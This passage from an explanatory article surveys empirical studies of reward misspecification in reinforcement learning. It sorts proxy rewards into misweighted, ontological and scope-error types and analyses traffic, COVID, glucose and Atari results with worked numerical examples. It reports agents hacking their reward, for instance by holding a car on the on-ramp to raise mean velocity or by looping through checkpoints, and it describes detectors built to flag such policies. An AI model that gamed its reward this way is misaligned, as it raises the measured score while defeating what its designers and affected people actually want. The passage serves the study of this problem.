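# Types of reward misspecification in empirical studies: misweighted terms, ontological mismatches and scope errors

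## Proxy rewards and the study that introduced the three types

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves at a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated road or a physical workshop. At each step it receives some information about the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in every state. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters so that its actions lead to more reward.

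What counts is reward over the whole run, not just at the next step. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measure a policy $\pi$ by its return, which for a given reward function $R$ comes to

$$J(\pi,R)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\cdots\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward that $R$ assigns to the agent's state and action at the first step, $r_1$ is the reward at the next step, and so on. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many runs of the policy, since both the policy and the environment may involve chance. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$, the value that Laidlaw and colleagues used in their simulated control tasks, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as the same reward now. The factor $1-\gamma$ in front only rescales the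 sum.

The designers' wishes enter this formula only through the function $R$, which has two versions. The true reward scores what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the function that training maximises in its place. Reward misspecification is any difference between the two, harmful or not. Reward hacking occurs when the agent's behaviour raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

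Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) write in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers use proxies because they are easier to measure or easier to optimise than the true reward. Their example is a recommender system meant to improve its users' subjective well-being. Well-being is hard to measure, so engineers use click-through rates or watch time instead. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that YouTube came to overemphasise watch time at the expense of user satisfaction. Even a designer who could measure everything would still have to decide how much weight to give each factor. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a reward for a self-driving car would have to weight arrival time, passenger comfort, compliance with traffic law and other factors.

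Designers usually choose a proxy that works for the behaviour they expect. Among ordinary human drivers, for instance, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed looks like a fair measure of traffic flow. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a function that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions visited by some base policy, such as a model of human driving. This excludes the negative of the true reward, which nobody would call a proxy, though maximising it would also lead to a low true reward. Training on a proxy can still carry the agent away from the behaviour the designers expected, into states where the correlation no longer holds.

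Outside the laboratory, the true reward is usually not written down. Experimenters therefore write two reward functions, designate one as the true reward, and train on the other, the proxy. They have considerable freedom in deciding which is which. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Pan and colleagues made the expected cost of treatment the true reward and a measure of health risk the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulation but reversed the roles, making health risk the true reward and using a proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin. A fall in "true reward" in such studies means worse performance on a goal the researchers chose, which readers might not have chosen.

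### Three types of misspecification

Earlier evidence of reward hacking came mostly from separate demonstrations, such as robots with a faulty sensor in tiny grid worlds, Atari agents that kept repeating the same stretch of a game to collect a small reward, and a text summariser that got worse after too much training against a learned reward. In a paper at the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations, Pan and colleagues studied how the problem changes as agents become more capable. They built nine proxy rewards across four simulated environments, paired each with an explicit true reward, and sorted the nine into three types, which they explain with examples from road traffic.

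Misweighting means that the proxy and the true reward contain the same terms but give them different relative importance. If the true reward combines commute time with acceleration (a stand-in for carbon emissions), a proxy that puts too little weight on acceleration underpenalises emissions. An ontological mismatch ("ontological misspecification" in the paper) means that the proxy and the true reward use different measures for the same concept, as when one represents congestion as high average commute time and the other as low average vehicle velocity. A scope error means that the proxy measures the right kind of thing over too small a domain, such as one place or period. For example, a city that finds it too expensive to monitor velocity on all roads might monitor only its highways, and so push congestion onto local streets.

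All three definitions compare one reward function with another without considering the agent's behaviour. A researcher can therefore assign a type before training an agent and check afterwards whether the type was related to the damage. Pan and colleagues offered the scheme only as an aid to interpreting their nine proxies.

### The four environments

Pan and colleagues looked for environments with complicated dynamics and with several goals to balance, since real tasks tend to have both.

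| Environment | What the agent observes | What the agent controls | Training algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | Position and velocity of each car it drives, and of the cars directly ahead and behind | Acceleration of each car it drives | PPO |
| COVID response | Daily test results, but not true infection numbers | Whether to raise, lower or keep the current stage of restrictions | PPO |
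| Blood glucose | The last four hours of glucose levels and insulin doses | The insulin dose, every five minutes | SAC |
| Atari Riverraid | The raw pixels of the screen | One of 18 actions, for moving or shooting | IMPALA |

The traffic environment runs on Flow, a framework for training driving agents that extends the traffic simulator SUMO. Most cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely accepted approximation of human driving in which each driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when too close to the car in front. The agent drives a few autonomous cars among them. In one of the two road layouts, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a straight highway. In the other, the highway narrows from four lanes to two and then to one, with between one and four cars under the agent's control and 10 to 20 under the human model. The agent cannot see the whole road network, and it can influence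 the other drivers only through how its own cars move.

For the COVID environment, Pan and colleagues adopted a simulator from *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* by Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020). It simulates individual people hour by hour as they move through homes, schools, shops and hospitals. Each person's illness follows a modified SEIR model, named after its four basic states: susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. A susceptible person avoids infection on a given day only if none of their contacts with infectious people transmits the virus. If each such contact transmits it with probability 0.03, the simulator's calibrated average, ten contacts in a day give an infection risk of $1-0.97^{10}$, or about 26 percent.

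The agent plays the government and moves between five stages of regulation, from stage 0 (no restrictions) to stage 4 (the strictest). Each stage bundles measures such as social distancing, masks, limits on gatherings and business closures. The agent acts on the figures available to the government, not on the true state of the epidemic. In a run without restrictions, Kompella and colleagues found that these figures both understated the spread of the virus and lagged behind it.

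Their own reward function, which predates the misspecification study, shows what designers actually write down in such a case. Leaving aside a small penalty for changing stage, it is

$$r=-0.4\,\max\left(\frac{n^{c}-C^{\max}}{C^{\max}},\,0\right)-0.1\left(\frac{\text{stage}}{4}\right)^{1.5}$$

where $n^{c}$ is the number of people in critical condition and $C^{\max}$ the capacity of the hospital. The default town has 1,000 inhabitants and room for ten critical patients. With 20 critical patients, then, the first term costs the agent 0.4, while the strictest stage costs 0.1 and stage 2 about 0.035. Somebody had to choose all of these numbers, and Kompella and colleagues call their conversion of stages into costs arbitrary: in real use, they write, policy makers would put in the actual economic costs. Pan and colleagues wrote different rewards for this environment, with health, economic and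 political costs as the ingredients, and took the attributes of the population from data on Austin, Texas.

In the glucose environment, the agent treats a simulated patient with Type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved the underlying simulator, which Ian Fox and colleagues extended for reinforcement learning in 2020. The patient eats meals, which raise blood glucose, and wears a monitor that gives noisy readings. Insulin lowers glucose, but too much can cause a hypoglycaemic episode, in which glucose falls dangerously low. The agent receives four hours of history at five-minute intervals, or 48 glucose readings and 48 insulin doses. This history is useful because insulin keeps working long after the injection.

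Unlike the study's other environments, Riverraid is an Atari game, in which the player flies a plane over a river and scores points by destroying enemies.

The abbreviations in the table's last column stand for three standard training methods. Each trains an actor, the network that picks actions, alongside a critic, a network that estimates future reward to guide updates to the actor. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much a single update can change the policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a bonus for varied actions and learns from stored past experience as well as new. IMPALA gathers experience from many copies of a game in parallel and corrects for those copies running slightly outdated policies. Pan and colleagues kept the settings of each environment's original code where these were available, apart from learning rate and network size. They sometimes changed the algorithm,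 as with the COVID simulator, for which Kompella and colleagues had used SAC. Because the algorithm varies with the environment, a difference between, say, glucose and traffic may reflect the training method as much as the reward.

### Training on the proxy, scoring on the true reward

For every pair of proxy and true rewards, Pan and colleagues train an agent on the proxy alone and then evaluate the finished policy on the true reward. They repeat this with agents of different capability and look at how both rewards change.

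*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* uses "optimisation power" to mean capability, defined as the effective range of policies that the agent can search. The experiments vary it mainly through model size, because a network with more parameters can represent more complicated policies, including some that a small network cannot express. Changing the width and depth of the networks, with actor and critic always kept the same size, varied the parameter count by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment. These networks are small by the standards of language models, and one of the traffic policies has a single hidden layer of four units.

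Larger models are not always more capable, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, so they checked the results against three other measures of optimisation power:

- **Training steps.** In Riverraid they trained an agent for longer and tracked both rewards along the way.
- **Action resolution.** In the traffic environment they rounded the acceleration that the agent chose to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.5, an output of 1.3 becomes 1.5. A smaller step allows finer control of the car.
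- **Observation quality.** In the COVID environment they raised the rate of random testing in the population, which brings the reported figures closer to the true number of infections.

Each check covers one environment, and none of them covers glucose, where the evidence on capability comes from model size alone.

They also checked whether their proxies had little to do with the true reward from the start, which would make the proxies' failure under training unsurprising. For a given model size, they took one snapshot of the agent from the first one percent of training and another from the point where it reached its highest proxy reward. They ran 30 trials with each snapshot and computed the correlation between proxy and true reward. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive in both snapshots, though lower in the trained agent. A designer who looked only at correlations might well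 have accepted most of these proxies.

### How the study judges misalignment and sharp transitions

Pan and colleagues make two judgments about each of the nine proxies. The first is whether the outcome is misaligned. To decide this, they plot proxy and true reward against the number of parameters and look for a drop in true reward as the model grows. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe misalignment as a policy with low true reward. If a proxy produced equally poor agents at every size, the outcome would count as misaligned under this description but not under the test for a drop.

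Pan and colleagues therefore compare larger and smaller agents trained on the same proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues identify reward hacking only when the optimised agent earns less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic environment, the base policy imitates the Intelligent Driver Model, a model of human driving. In the COVID environment, it imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used. If a large traffic agent earned less true reward than a small one but more than the base policy, Pan and colleagues would record a misaligned outcome, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it reward hacking.

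The second verdict is whether a transition is sharp, meaning that behaviour changes suddenly and true reward falls steeply as optimisation power grows. Pan and colleagues call this a "phase transition" and describe it as a critical threshold at which the proxy reward rises rapidly and the true reward falls rapidly. They mark these thresholds on their plots with dashed red lines. They also compared the policies' behaviour on either side of several of these lines, and report that it typically shifts at the same point as the reward. They give no numerical rule for how steep the fall must be, so the verdict depends on the shape of the curve and a description of the behaviour.

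The number of points on the curve therefore matters, and the paper's benchmark for detecting misbehaving policies gives some idea of it. For this benchmark, one of the three authors labelled policies of different sizes as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous, based on their true reward relative to the others. Removing the ambiguous ones left between 10 and 23 policies for each of the five environment-and-proxy pairs. True reward was averaged over five runs per policy in traffic and 32 in COVID. At most a couple of dozen policies, spread over a hundredfold range of sizes or more, leave gaps, and a steady decline inside one of those gaps would look just like a jump. The change in behaviour is some extra evidence that the break is real, but it also comes from comparing policies on either side of a gap.

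## Misweighted terms

Pan and colleagues define misweighting only in words, so the notation below is a restatement and does not come from their paper. Suppose that $n$ features matter to the designers, each a measurable quantity such as commute time, and let $\phi_i(s,a)$ be the value of feature $i$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The true reward $R$ and the proxy $\tilde R$ are then

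$$R(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\phi_i(s,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde R(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

Both sums run over the same features, and only the weights differ. A penalty is a feature with a negative weight, so a proxy that underpenalises acceleration has an acceleration weight too close to zero. (At exactly zero the term drops out altogether, a borderline case for the classification.)

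The return splits up in the same way, because it is an average of discounted rewards:

$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,F_i(\pi)$$

where $F_i(\pi)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ would earn if feature $i$ were the whole reward. All that matters about a policy is therefore its $n$ feature scores. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so a misweighting is always an error in the ratios between weights. With two features there is only one ratio to get wrong.

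A weighted sum can represent complicated rewards, since each feature can be a complicated function of the state. The hospital term in Kompella and colleagues' COVID reward, for instance, is zero until the hospital is full. The weighted sum is still an idealisation, however. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) assume a linear return when they prove guarantees for their method of correcting faulty rewards. But they note that the true rewards in their test environments, several of which come from Pan and colleagues, are mostly not linear in any features a designer would be likely to know in advance.

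### When a wrong weight changes the best policy

A constructed example shows how far off a weight can be before an agent chooses the wrong policy. The agent can choose policy A, B or C, which score (10, 0), (8, 6) and (2, 9) on two features. The true weights are (1, 1), so the policies' true rewards are 10, 14 and 11, and B is best. The proxy keeps the first weight at 1 and changes the second to $w$.

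| Second weight $w$ | Proxy reward of A | Proxy reward of B | Proxy reward of C | Best policy under the proxy | True reward of that policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 10 | 23 | 24.5 | C | 11 |
| 1 (correct) | 10 | 14 | 11 | B | 14 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 6.5 | B | 14 |
| 0.34 | 10 | 10.04 | 5.06 | B | 14 |
| 0.33 | 10 | 9.98 | 4.97 | A | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 | A | 10 |

A and B tie when $10=8+6w$, at $w=1/3$. B and C tie when $8+6w=2+9w$, at $w=2$. For any $w$ between 1/3 and 2, a fully optimised agent still picks B, so the wrong weight does not reduce the true reward. Just below 1/3, the agent switches to A and the true reward drops from 14 to 10. Lowering $w$ further, even to zero, does not reduce it any more.

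Each policy's proxy reward is a straight line when plotted against $w$, and the agent picks the policy whose line is highest. Its choice can therefore change only where two lines cross. Close to a crossing, the two policies have almost the same proxy reward, so training barely distinguishes them. At $w=0.33$, A is ahead of B by only 0.02 on the proxy but behind by 4 on the true reward.

Real environments offer far more than three policies. If there are finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and the number of such policies is finite, so thresholds still exist. They may lie so close together that the true reward seems to change gradually. With continuous actions, such as the accelerations in the traffic environment, it can actually do so. Suppose that the agent can reach every compromise $(x,y)$ with $x^2+y^2=100$. The true reward of the best policy under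 the proxy is then 14.1 at the correct weight, 13.4 at $w=0.5$, 12.6 at $w=1/3$ and 10 at $w=0$. The same errors in the weight now produce a gradual loss. A designer could not tell from the weights alone which of these patterns to expect, because the pattern depends on the compromises available in the environment.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared methods that repeatedly revise a reward function using preference judgements simulated from the true reward. Under several competing methods, the agent's performance oscillated or got worse as more judgements came in. They attribute this to small changes in the reward function causing large changes in how well the resulting policy performs.

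Misweighting can also do harm without changing the optimal policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a proxy misspecified only if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the optimal policy for the true reward. By that test, the proxy with a weight of 0.5 in the three-policy example is not misspecified. But it ranks A above C, while the true reward does the opposite. An agent that moved from C to A during training, before finding B, would raise its proxy reward from 6.5 to 10 and lower its true reward from 11 to 10. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy is "unhackable" only if it equals the true reward up to scaling. This standard is too strict to be much use to a designer, but it does mean that an agent that stops short of the optimum can lose true reward even when the weight is on the safe side of the threshold.

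Pan and colleagues' experiments vary the agent, not the weight. To apply the example to them, we can fix the second weight at 0.25, which gives A, B and C proxy rewards of 10, 9.5 and 4.25. If only a large network can express the skilful driving that A requires, a small network settles on B and earns a true reward of 14, while a large one finds A and earns 10. This is a misaligned outcome in Pan and colleagues' sense. But if even the smallest network can express A, networks of every size earn 10. True reward then does not drop as size increases, so a test for such a drop cannot detect the 4 points lost to the wrong weight at every size. Detecting that loss would require a comparison with an agent trained on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues include such agents for the simulated control tasks they study, but Pan and colleagues' protocol trains only on the proxy.

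Designers choose bad weights partly because they misjudge how rewards add up over time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that many cases of reward hacking arise because people misjudge the cumulative effect of small rewards or of several objectives together. They give the example of a racing agent that loops through checkpoints and never finishes. Suppose that finishing earns 100 points and each checkpoint earns 1. An agent that can pass a checkpoint every five steps collects 200 points in a run of 1,000 steps by going round in circles, so a ratio of 100 to 1, which looks safe for any single step, is too low for the whole run.

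### The four misweighted proxies

Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies are misweightings. Only one of these, the lane-change proxy, was judged misaligned, and it also showed a sharp transition.

| Environment | Objective as the paper summarises it | Change made in the proxy | Misaligned outcome | Sharp transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Minimise commute and accelerations | Underpenalises acceleration | No | No |
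| Traffic | Minimise commute and accelerations | Underpenalises lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Balance economic, health and political cost | Underpenalises health cost | No | No |
| Atari Riverraid | Score points under smooth movement | Downweights movement | No | No |

Pan and colleagues do not give the weights in their paper. They refer readers to an appendix for full details of the tasks, but the appendix contains plots of the rewards, not their formulas. Later studies that use the environments do not give them either. Laidlaw and colleagues describe their rewards in words, and both they and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose other proxies for the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators, so neither study repeats any of the four misweighting experiments.

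This limits what the three negative verdicts can show. "Underpenalises health cost" could mean that the proxy gives health 90 percent of its correct weight or 1 percent. If the weight stayed above the relevant threshold, a larger agent had no reason to behave worse, and the result reflects the size of that error more than misweighting in general. With Kompella and colleagues' published weights, a designer would have to cut the hospital weight to less than a quarter of its value before a day at twice the hospital's capacity was penalised less than a day of the strictest restrictions. Pan and colleagues used a different reward, so this calculation doesn't establish their threshold, but a modest error in the health weight could plausibly leave the best policy unchanged.

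The positive verdict also has gaps. The summary of the traffic objective mentions commute and accelerations but not lane changes. The lane-change proxy counts as a misweighting only if the true reward contains a lane-change term that the summary leaves out. The paper also lists acceleration as the agent's only control and does not explain how its cars change lanes. It reports that true reward fell sharply as the networks grew, but not what the larger networks did on the road. The traffic behavior that Pan and colleagues do describe came from a different proxy.

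They do give some information about correlation. Pan and colleagues report that proxy and true reward can correlate positively and reward hacking still occur, and the label on the figure they cite for this points to the highway bottleneck, the road layout with several lanes. That is probably the lane-change proxy. The three-policy example makes the finding unsurprising. If two features vary independently and by equal amounts, the correlation between a true reward with weights (1, 1) and a proxy with weights (1, $w$) is

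$$r=\frac{1+w}{\sqrt{2(1+w^2)}}$$

The correlation is 0.89 at the dangerous threshold of $w=1/3$, and 0.71 even at $w=0$. Every term in a misweighted proxy is also in the true reward, so the two will usually correlate well, whichever side of a threshold the proxy is on.

### The Atari proxy over longer training

Pan and colleagues record no misaligned outcome for the misweighted Atari proxy, but in their check on longer training they report harm from what looks like the same proxy. The true reward in that check favours surviving for as many frames as possible while moving smoothly, and the proxy penalises jerky movement too little. Both rewards rose early in training, but further training on the proxy then lowered the true reward.

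The constructed example reproduces this shape if we add a weak starting policy, D, that scores (5, 4). With the second weight at 0.25, as an agent progresses from D to B to A, its proxy reward rises from 6 to 9.5 to 10, while its true reward rises from 9 to 14 and then falls to 10. The agent starts out bad at both features, so learning improves both. Once it can no longer improve both, it can gain proxy reward only by giving up some of the underweighted feature.

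The two results may concern slightly different rewards. The summary table gives the Atari objective as scoring points, but the description of the training experiment gives it as staying alive. These objectives overlap because a plane in Riverraid gains points by surviving long enough to pass checkpoints.

Even if the proxy is the same, the results are compatible, because the table's findings depend on model size. Networks of every size may have passed the peak by the end of training and ended up with similarly reduced true rewards, so no drop appeared between small and large networks. Or the agents behind the table may have stopped training before the decline began. The paper does not discuss the discrepancy. The training experiment may have been added late, since the abstract of an earlier workshop version by Pan and colleagues lists model capacity, action resolution and observation noise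 as the capabilities they varied, and the later abstract adds training time.

Optimisation power includes training steps as well as model size, so the Atari proxy does reduce true reward as optimisation power grows. The count of misweighted proxies with a misaligned outcome should therefore be two out of four, although the Atari result comes from a single agent in a single game.

### The acceleration proxy in the detection benchmark

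The results for the acceleration proxy are similarly puzzling. The summary table records neither a misaligned outcome nor a sharp transition. But Pan and colleagues' benchmark for detecting misbehaving policies includes a set called "Traffic-Mer - misweighting", trained on the road layout where cars merge from an on-ramp. They labelled seven of its ten policies problematic.

The paper doesn't specify which proxy the merge set used, but it was probably the acceleration proxy. The summary table lists only one other misweighted traffic proxy, which concerns lane changes and so suits the multi-lane bottleneck. The benchmark has a separate misweighting set for the bottleneck, in which nine of the 12 policies are problematic. This inference could be wrong if the benchmark contains a variant that the table omits.

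If the proxies match, the labels explain much of the conflict. A policy is "problematic" if its true reward is low relative to the other policies, so a set of ten competent drivers, three of them outstanding, could produce the same count as a set in which seven drive dangerously. The table shows whether true reward falls as networks grow, which can't be determined from the proportion of problematic policies.

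The results hint that the seven problematic policies behaved differently from the three acceptable ones, but the sample is very small. Each of the paper's three detectors compares a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy and gives it a higher score the more they differ. The best detectors on this set reached an AUROC of 81.0 percent, which is the probability that a random problematic policy scores higher than a random acceptable one. There are only 21 such pairs, and 81.0 percent corresponds to 17 of them. All three detectors peaked at 0.824 on the F-1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that get flagged. Flagging all ten policies gives the same score.

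Other parts of the paper favour the table's "No". Pan and colleagues write that highly correlated pairs of proxy and true reward do not exhibit reward hacking, and the labels on the figures they cite for this contain the abbreviation "accel". The trusted policy may be another clue. For each set, they picked a small-to-medium network with acceptable true reward. The one for the merge misweighting set has two hidden layers of 96 units, making it the largest of the benchmark's five trusted networks. The one for the scope-error set on the same road has two layers of 16. A trusted network as large as the first would make sense if many of the problematic policies were small networks that simply drove badly. True reward would then have improved with size, and the table would be right. If the problematic policies were mostly larger than the trusted one, the "No" would be hard to defend, but the paper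 does not give their sizes.

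## Ontological mismatches

A designer can repair a misweighted proxy by changing its weights. In an ontological mismatch the weights may be perfect, because the fault lies in one of the quantities they multiply: the proxy uses a different measure of the same concept. In the notation introduced for misweighting, let $\phi_1$ be the true reward's measure of the concept and $\psi$ the proxy's measure of it. Then

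$$R=w_1\phi_1+\sum_{i=2}^{n}w_i\,\phi_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde R=w_1\psi+\sum_{i=2}^{n}w_i\,\phi_i$$

For traffic, $\phi_1$ could be negative mean commute time and $\psi$ could be mean velocity. The other terms, such as the one for acceleration, stay the same.

Some substitutions are harmless. If $\psi$ is $\phi_1$ in other units, say minutes instead of seconds, multiplying the weight by 60 restores the true reward. But in general no choice of weights will do this, and reweighting can fail even when the two measures rank every individual case the same way. For example, a car that covers a fixed stretch of road at a higher velocity always arrives sooner, so velocity and journey time rank single journeys identically. However, they can rank outcomes for a whole road of cars differently, because the reward has to average over the cars, and the average velocity does not determine the average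 journey time.

The formula leaves out the "same concept" part of the definition, since $\psi$ could be any function. Somebody has to judge whether commute time and velocity both measure congestion. That judgement is easy for traffic but harder for some of the other proxies that Pan and colleagues classify as ontological mismatches.

### Two meanings of "ontological"

AI researchers use the word "ontology" for the set of states and objects that an agent's model of the world contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) points out that when an agent replaces its model with a better one, a goal that its programmers specified in terms of the old model may no longer be well defined. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

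His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent can work out how good any state is. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not refer to them at all, so the agent has to translate its goal before it can plan.

De Blanc tested one translation method on a very small case. An agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that there are five. His program looked for a probabilistic map between the two models that would allow each to be used to predict the agent's moves and observations in the other. The best map after ten runs matched the two ends of the old corridor to the two ends of the new one and split the new middle position about evenly between the old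 model's two inner positions. Under this map, the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end. He describes the method as ad hoc and as requiring too much computation for large models.

Pan and colleagues' experiments do not produce an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense. The simulator computes the proxy reward at every step, so the reward is well defined whatever the agent's network has learned about traffic or disease. The mismatch is between two formulas, both fixed before training starts, and improving the agent's model of the world does not reduce it. An ontological crisis, by contrast, could happen to an agent even if its designers had specified its original goal correctly.

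De Blanc notes that an agent can avoid an ontological crisis if its goal refers only to its own inputs, as in reinforcement learning. He finds this unsatisfactory because the reward is only a proxy for the changes in the environment that the builders care about. Reinforcement learning therefore avoids ontological crises but is exposed to reward misspecification.

### The four ontological proxies

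Pan and colleagues built one ontological proxy for each of their four environments. Three of the four proxies produced a misaligned outcome, and two of those three also produced a sharp transition.

| Environment | What the true reward measures | What the proxy measures | What larger networks did | Misaligned outcome | Sharp transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge | Mean commute time | Mean velocity | Stopped the car on the ramp | Yes | Yes |
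| COVID response | Health, economic and political cost | Health and economic cost | Imposed restrictions earlier | Yes | Yes |
| Blood glucose | Expected cost of treatment | Health risk | Gave more insulin | Yes | No |
| Atari Riverraid | Game score | Survival with little shooting | Survived longer and shot less | No | No |

The glucose row follows the text of their paper, which differs from the paper's summary table. The table gives the objective as minimising health risk, while the text describes health risk as the proxy and expected cost as the true reward. Only the text's version fits the verdict, because larger networks reduced health risk, which would have been an improvement if risk had been the objective.

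### Mean velocity in place of mean commute time

In the merging layout, an agent with a small network learns to drive its car from the on-ramp onto the highway. Highway cars have to slow down a little to let it in, which lowers the mean velocity. An agent with a larger network stops its car on the ramp and never merges. The highway cars, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, then keep their speed, so the mean velocity rises. The mean commute time also rises, because the passengers in the stopped car go nowhere.

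A constructed example shows how average speed and average commute time can rise together. In it, 21 cars each have to cover 1,000 metres, 20 on the highway and one on the ramp. While the agent holds the ramp car, that car's speed counts as 0 m/s. Its commute time counts as 270 seconds, although it has not arrived by then.

| | Ramp car merges | Agent holds ramp car for 270 s |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
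| Speed of each highway car | 27 m/s | 30 m/s |
| **Mean speed** | **26.7 m/s** | **28.6 m/s** |
| Time of ramp car | 50 s | 270 s |
| Time of each highway car | 37.0 s | 33.3 s |
| **Mean time** | **37.7 s** | **44.6 s** |

Holding the car takes 20 m/s off the total of the speeds and adds 3 m/s for each of the 20 others, a net gain of 40 m/s. On the clock, the others save 3.7 seconds each, or 74 seconds between them, while the ramp car loses 220. The difference comes from what happens to a car that slows to a stop. If $N$ cars travel a distance $d$ at velocities $v_1,\dots,v_N$, then

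$$\text{mean velocity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}v_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{mean time}=\frac{d}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{v_j}$$

Stopping a car reduces the first sum by at most the car's speed, however long it stands still. In the second sum, the car's contribution grows without limit as its velocity approaches zero. An agent that maximises mean velocity can therefore stop a car for only a small, fixed loss of reward.

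If the car in the example could wait on the ramp for a gap and then enter without slowing anyone, a delay of up to 74 seconds would leave the mean commute time no worse than merging immediately. Rewarding mean velocity gives the car no reason to stop waiting after that, because a stationary car counts as 0 m/s however long it has waited.

Whether the two measures disagree also depends on the number of cars on the highway. With the speeds above, holding the ramp car raises mean velocity if there are at least seven highway cars, but it lowers the mean time only if there are at least 60. The measures therefore disagree when there are between 7 and 59. With six or fewer, both favour merging, so a designer who tested the velocity proxy on a nearly empty road would find nothing wrong with it.

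Only the larger networks stopped the car, perhaps because they were better at discovering that stopping raises the proxy reward. An agent that brakes loses its own speed at once, and the gain comes later, in the speeds of other cars, most of which it cannot observe. Larger networks can also express policies that small ones cannot, but this does not seem to explain the result, since braking and staying put needs hardly any network. Merging smoothly looks much harder, yet the trusted policy in Pan and colleagues' detection benchmark for this proxy achieves acceptable true reward with a single hidden layer of four units. The paper does not test any explanation for why only the larger networks stopped.

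When Laidlaw and colleagues later trained agents on average speed, with total commute time as the true reward, the agents also blocked the ramp. Their median true reward over five training runs was about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for the base policy and −930 for agents trained directly on the true reward. The agents trained on average speed therefore did far worse than ordinary drivers would have. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose agent controls a fleet of cars on the ramp, describe the same blockage and note that it keeps other vehicles from entering the highway.

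### COVID restrictions without political cost

Pan and colleagues use intensive-care occupancy to represent public health and the stage of restrictions to represent the economy. Their COVID proxy leaves out the political cost, so it arguably omits a term rather than measuring one differently.

Pan and colleagues found that a larger network raises the stage of restrictions earlier than a smaller one does. This keeps both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger network does well on the two things the proxy measures. But its policy is politically difficult because the restrictions are strict when the public can see few signs of infection, which they write may foment unrest.

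A simple example shows why the proxy rewards acting early. Suppose that infections, starting from eight, double every week without restrictions and halve every week with them. One government imposes restrictions immediately, lifts them after three weeks, when there is one infection, and imposes them again three weeks later, when there are eight. After nine weeks it has one infection and has spent six weeks under restrictions. Another government waits three weeks, until there are 64 infections, and then keeps restrictions in place for six weeks. It also ends with one infection after six weeks of restrictions, but its peak was eight times as high. A reward based only on infections and restrictions will always be higher for the first government, even though its citizens went into lockdown twice when there were only eight infections.

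Whether the larger agent does harm therefore depends entirely on the political term. Someone who thinks governments should act before hospitals fill up could judge the larger agent's policy to be the better of the two. Kompella and colleagues had no political term in their reward. Pan and colleagues added one to the true reward, so the early restrictions count as a loss by definition.

Their check on observation quality used the same kind of proxy. With more random testing, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly. This could be because better testing lets the agent respond to infections that the public has not noticed yet, but the paper reports only the rewards for this check, not the timing of the restrictions.

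Later descriptions of the behaviour are less favourable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that an agent trained without the political cost maintains a high level of lockdown even when infection rates are low, which is hard to reconcile with a low average level of restrictions. Laidlaw and colleagues report a median true reward of −29.6 for agents trained on the proxy, compared with −12.3 for the base policy and −2.7 for agents trained on the true reward. The proxy-trained agents' true reward had a standard deviation of 6.9 between runs. The accounts may differ because they describe different agents, some of which impose restrictions early and then relax them while others never relax them.

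Results from the detection benchmark suggest that problematic policies may act much like acceptable ones most of the time and very differently at a few moments, such as the day on which restrictions begin. The benchmark's detectors summarise a policy's step-by-step differences from the trusted policy either by their mean or by their range, the gap between the largest and the smallest. On the COVID set, the two detectors that use the mean ranked a problematic policy above an acceptable one in 45 and 60 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50, while the detector that uses the range did so in 88 percent. On the merging set with the velocity proxy, the two mean detectors scored 53 and 55 percent and the range detector 71. With only 13 policies in the COVID set and 23 in the merging set, this explanation remains a guess.

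### Health risk in place of treatment cost

The glucose proxy is based on a measure of glycaemic risk from the medical literature, which reflects how likely the patient is to have an acute hypoglycaemic episode. The true reward is the expected cost of treatment (hospital visits and insulin). Pan and colleagues have in mind a patient with little money, who might choose the cheapest treatment over the safest one.

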